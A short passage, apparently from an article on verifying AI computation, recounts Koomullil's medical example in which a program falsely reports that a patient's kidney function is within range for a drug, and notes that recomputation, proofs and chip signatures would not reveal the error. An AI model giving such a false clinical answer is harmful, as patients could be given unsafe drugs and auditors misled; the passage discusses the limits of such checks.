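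In Koomullil's medical example, the program produced a false claim that a patient's kidney function was within the range for a drug, when it was too low. An auditor could recompute that answer bit for bit, check a proof of every multiplication and verify the chip's signature without detecting the error.
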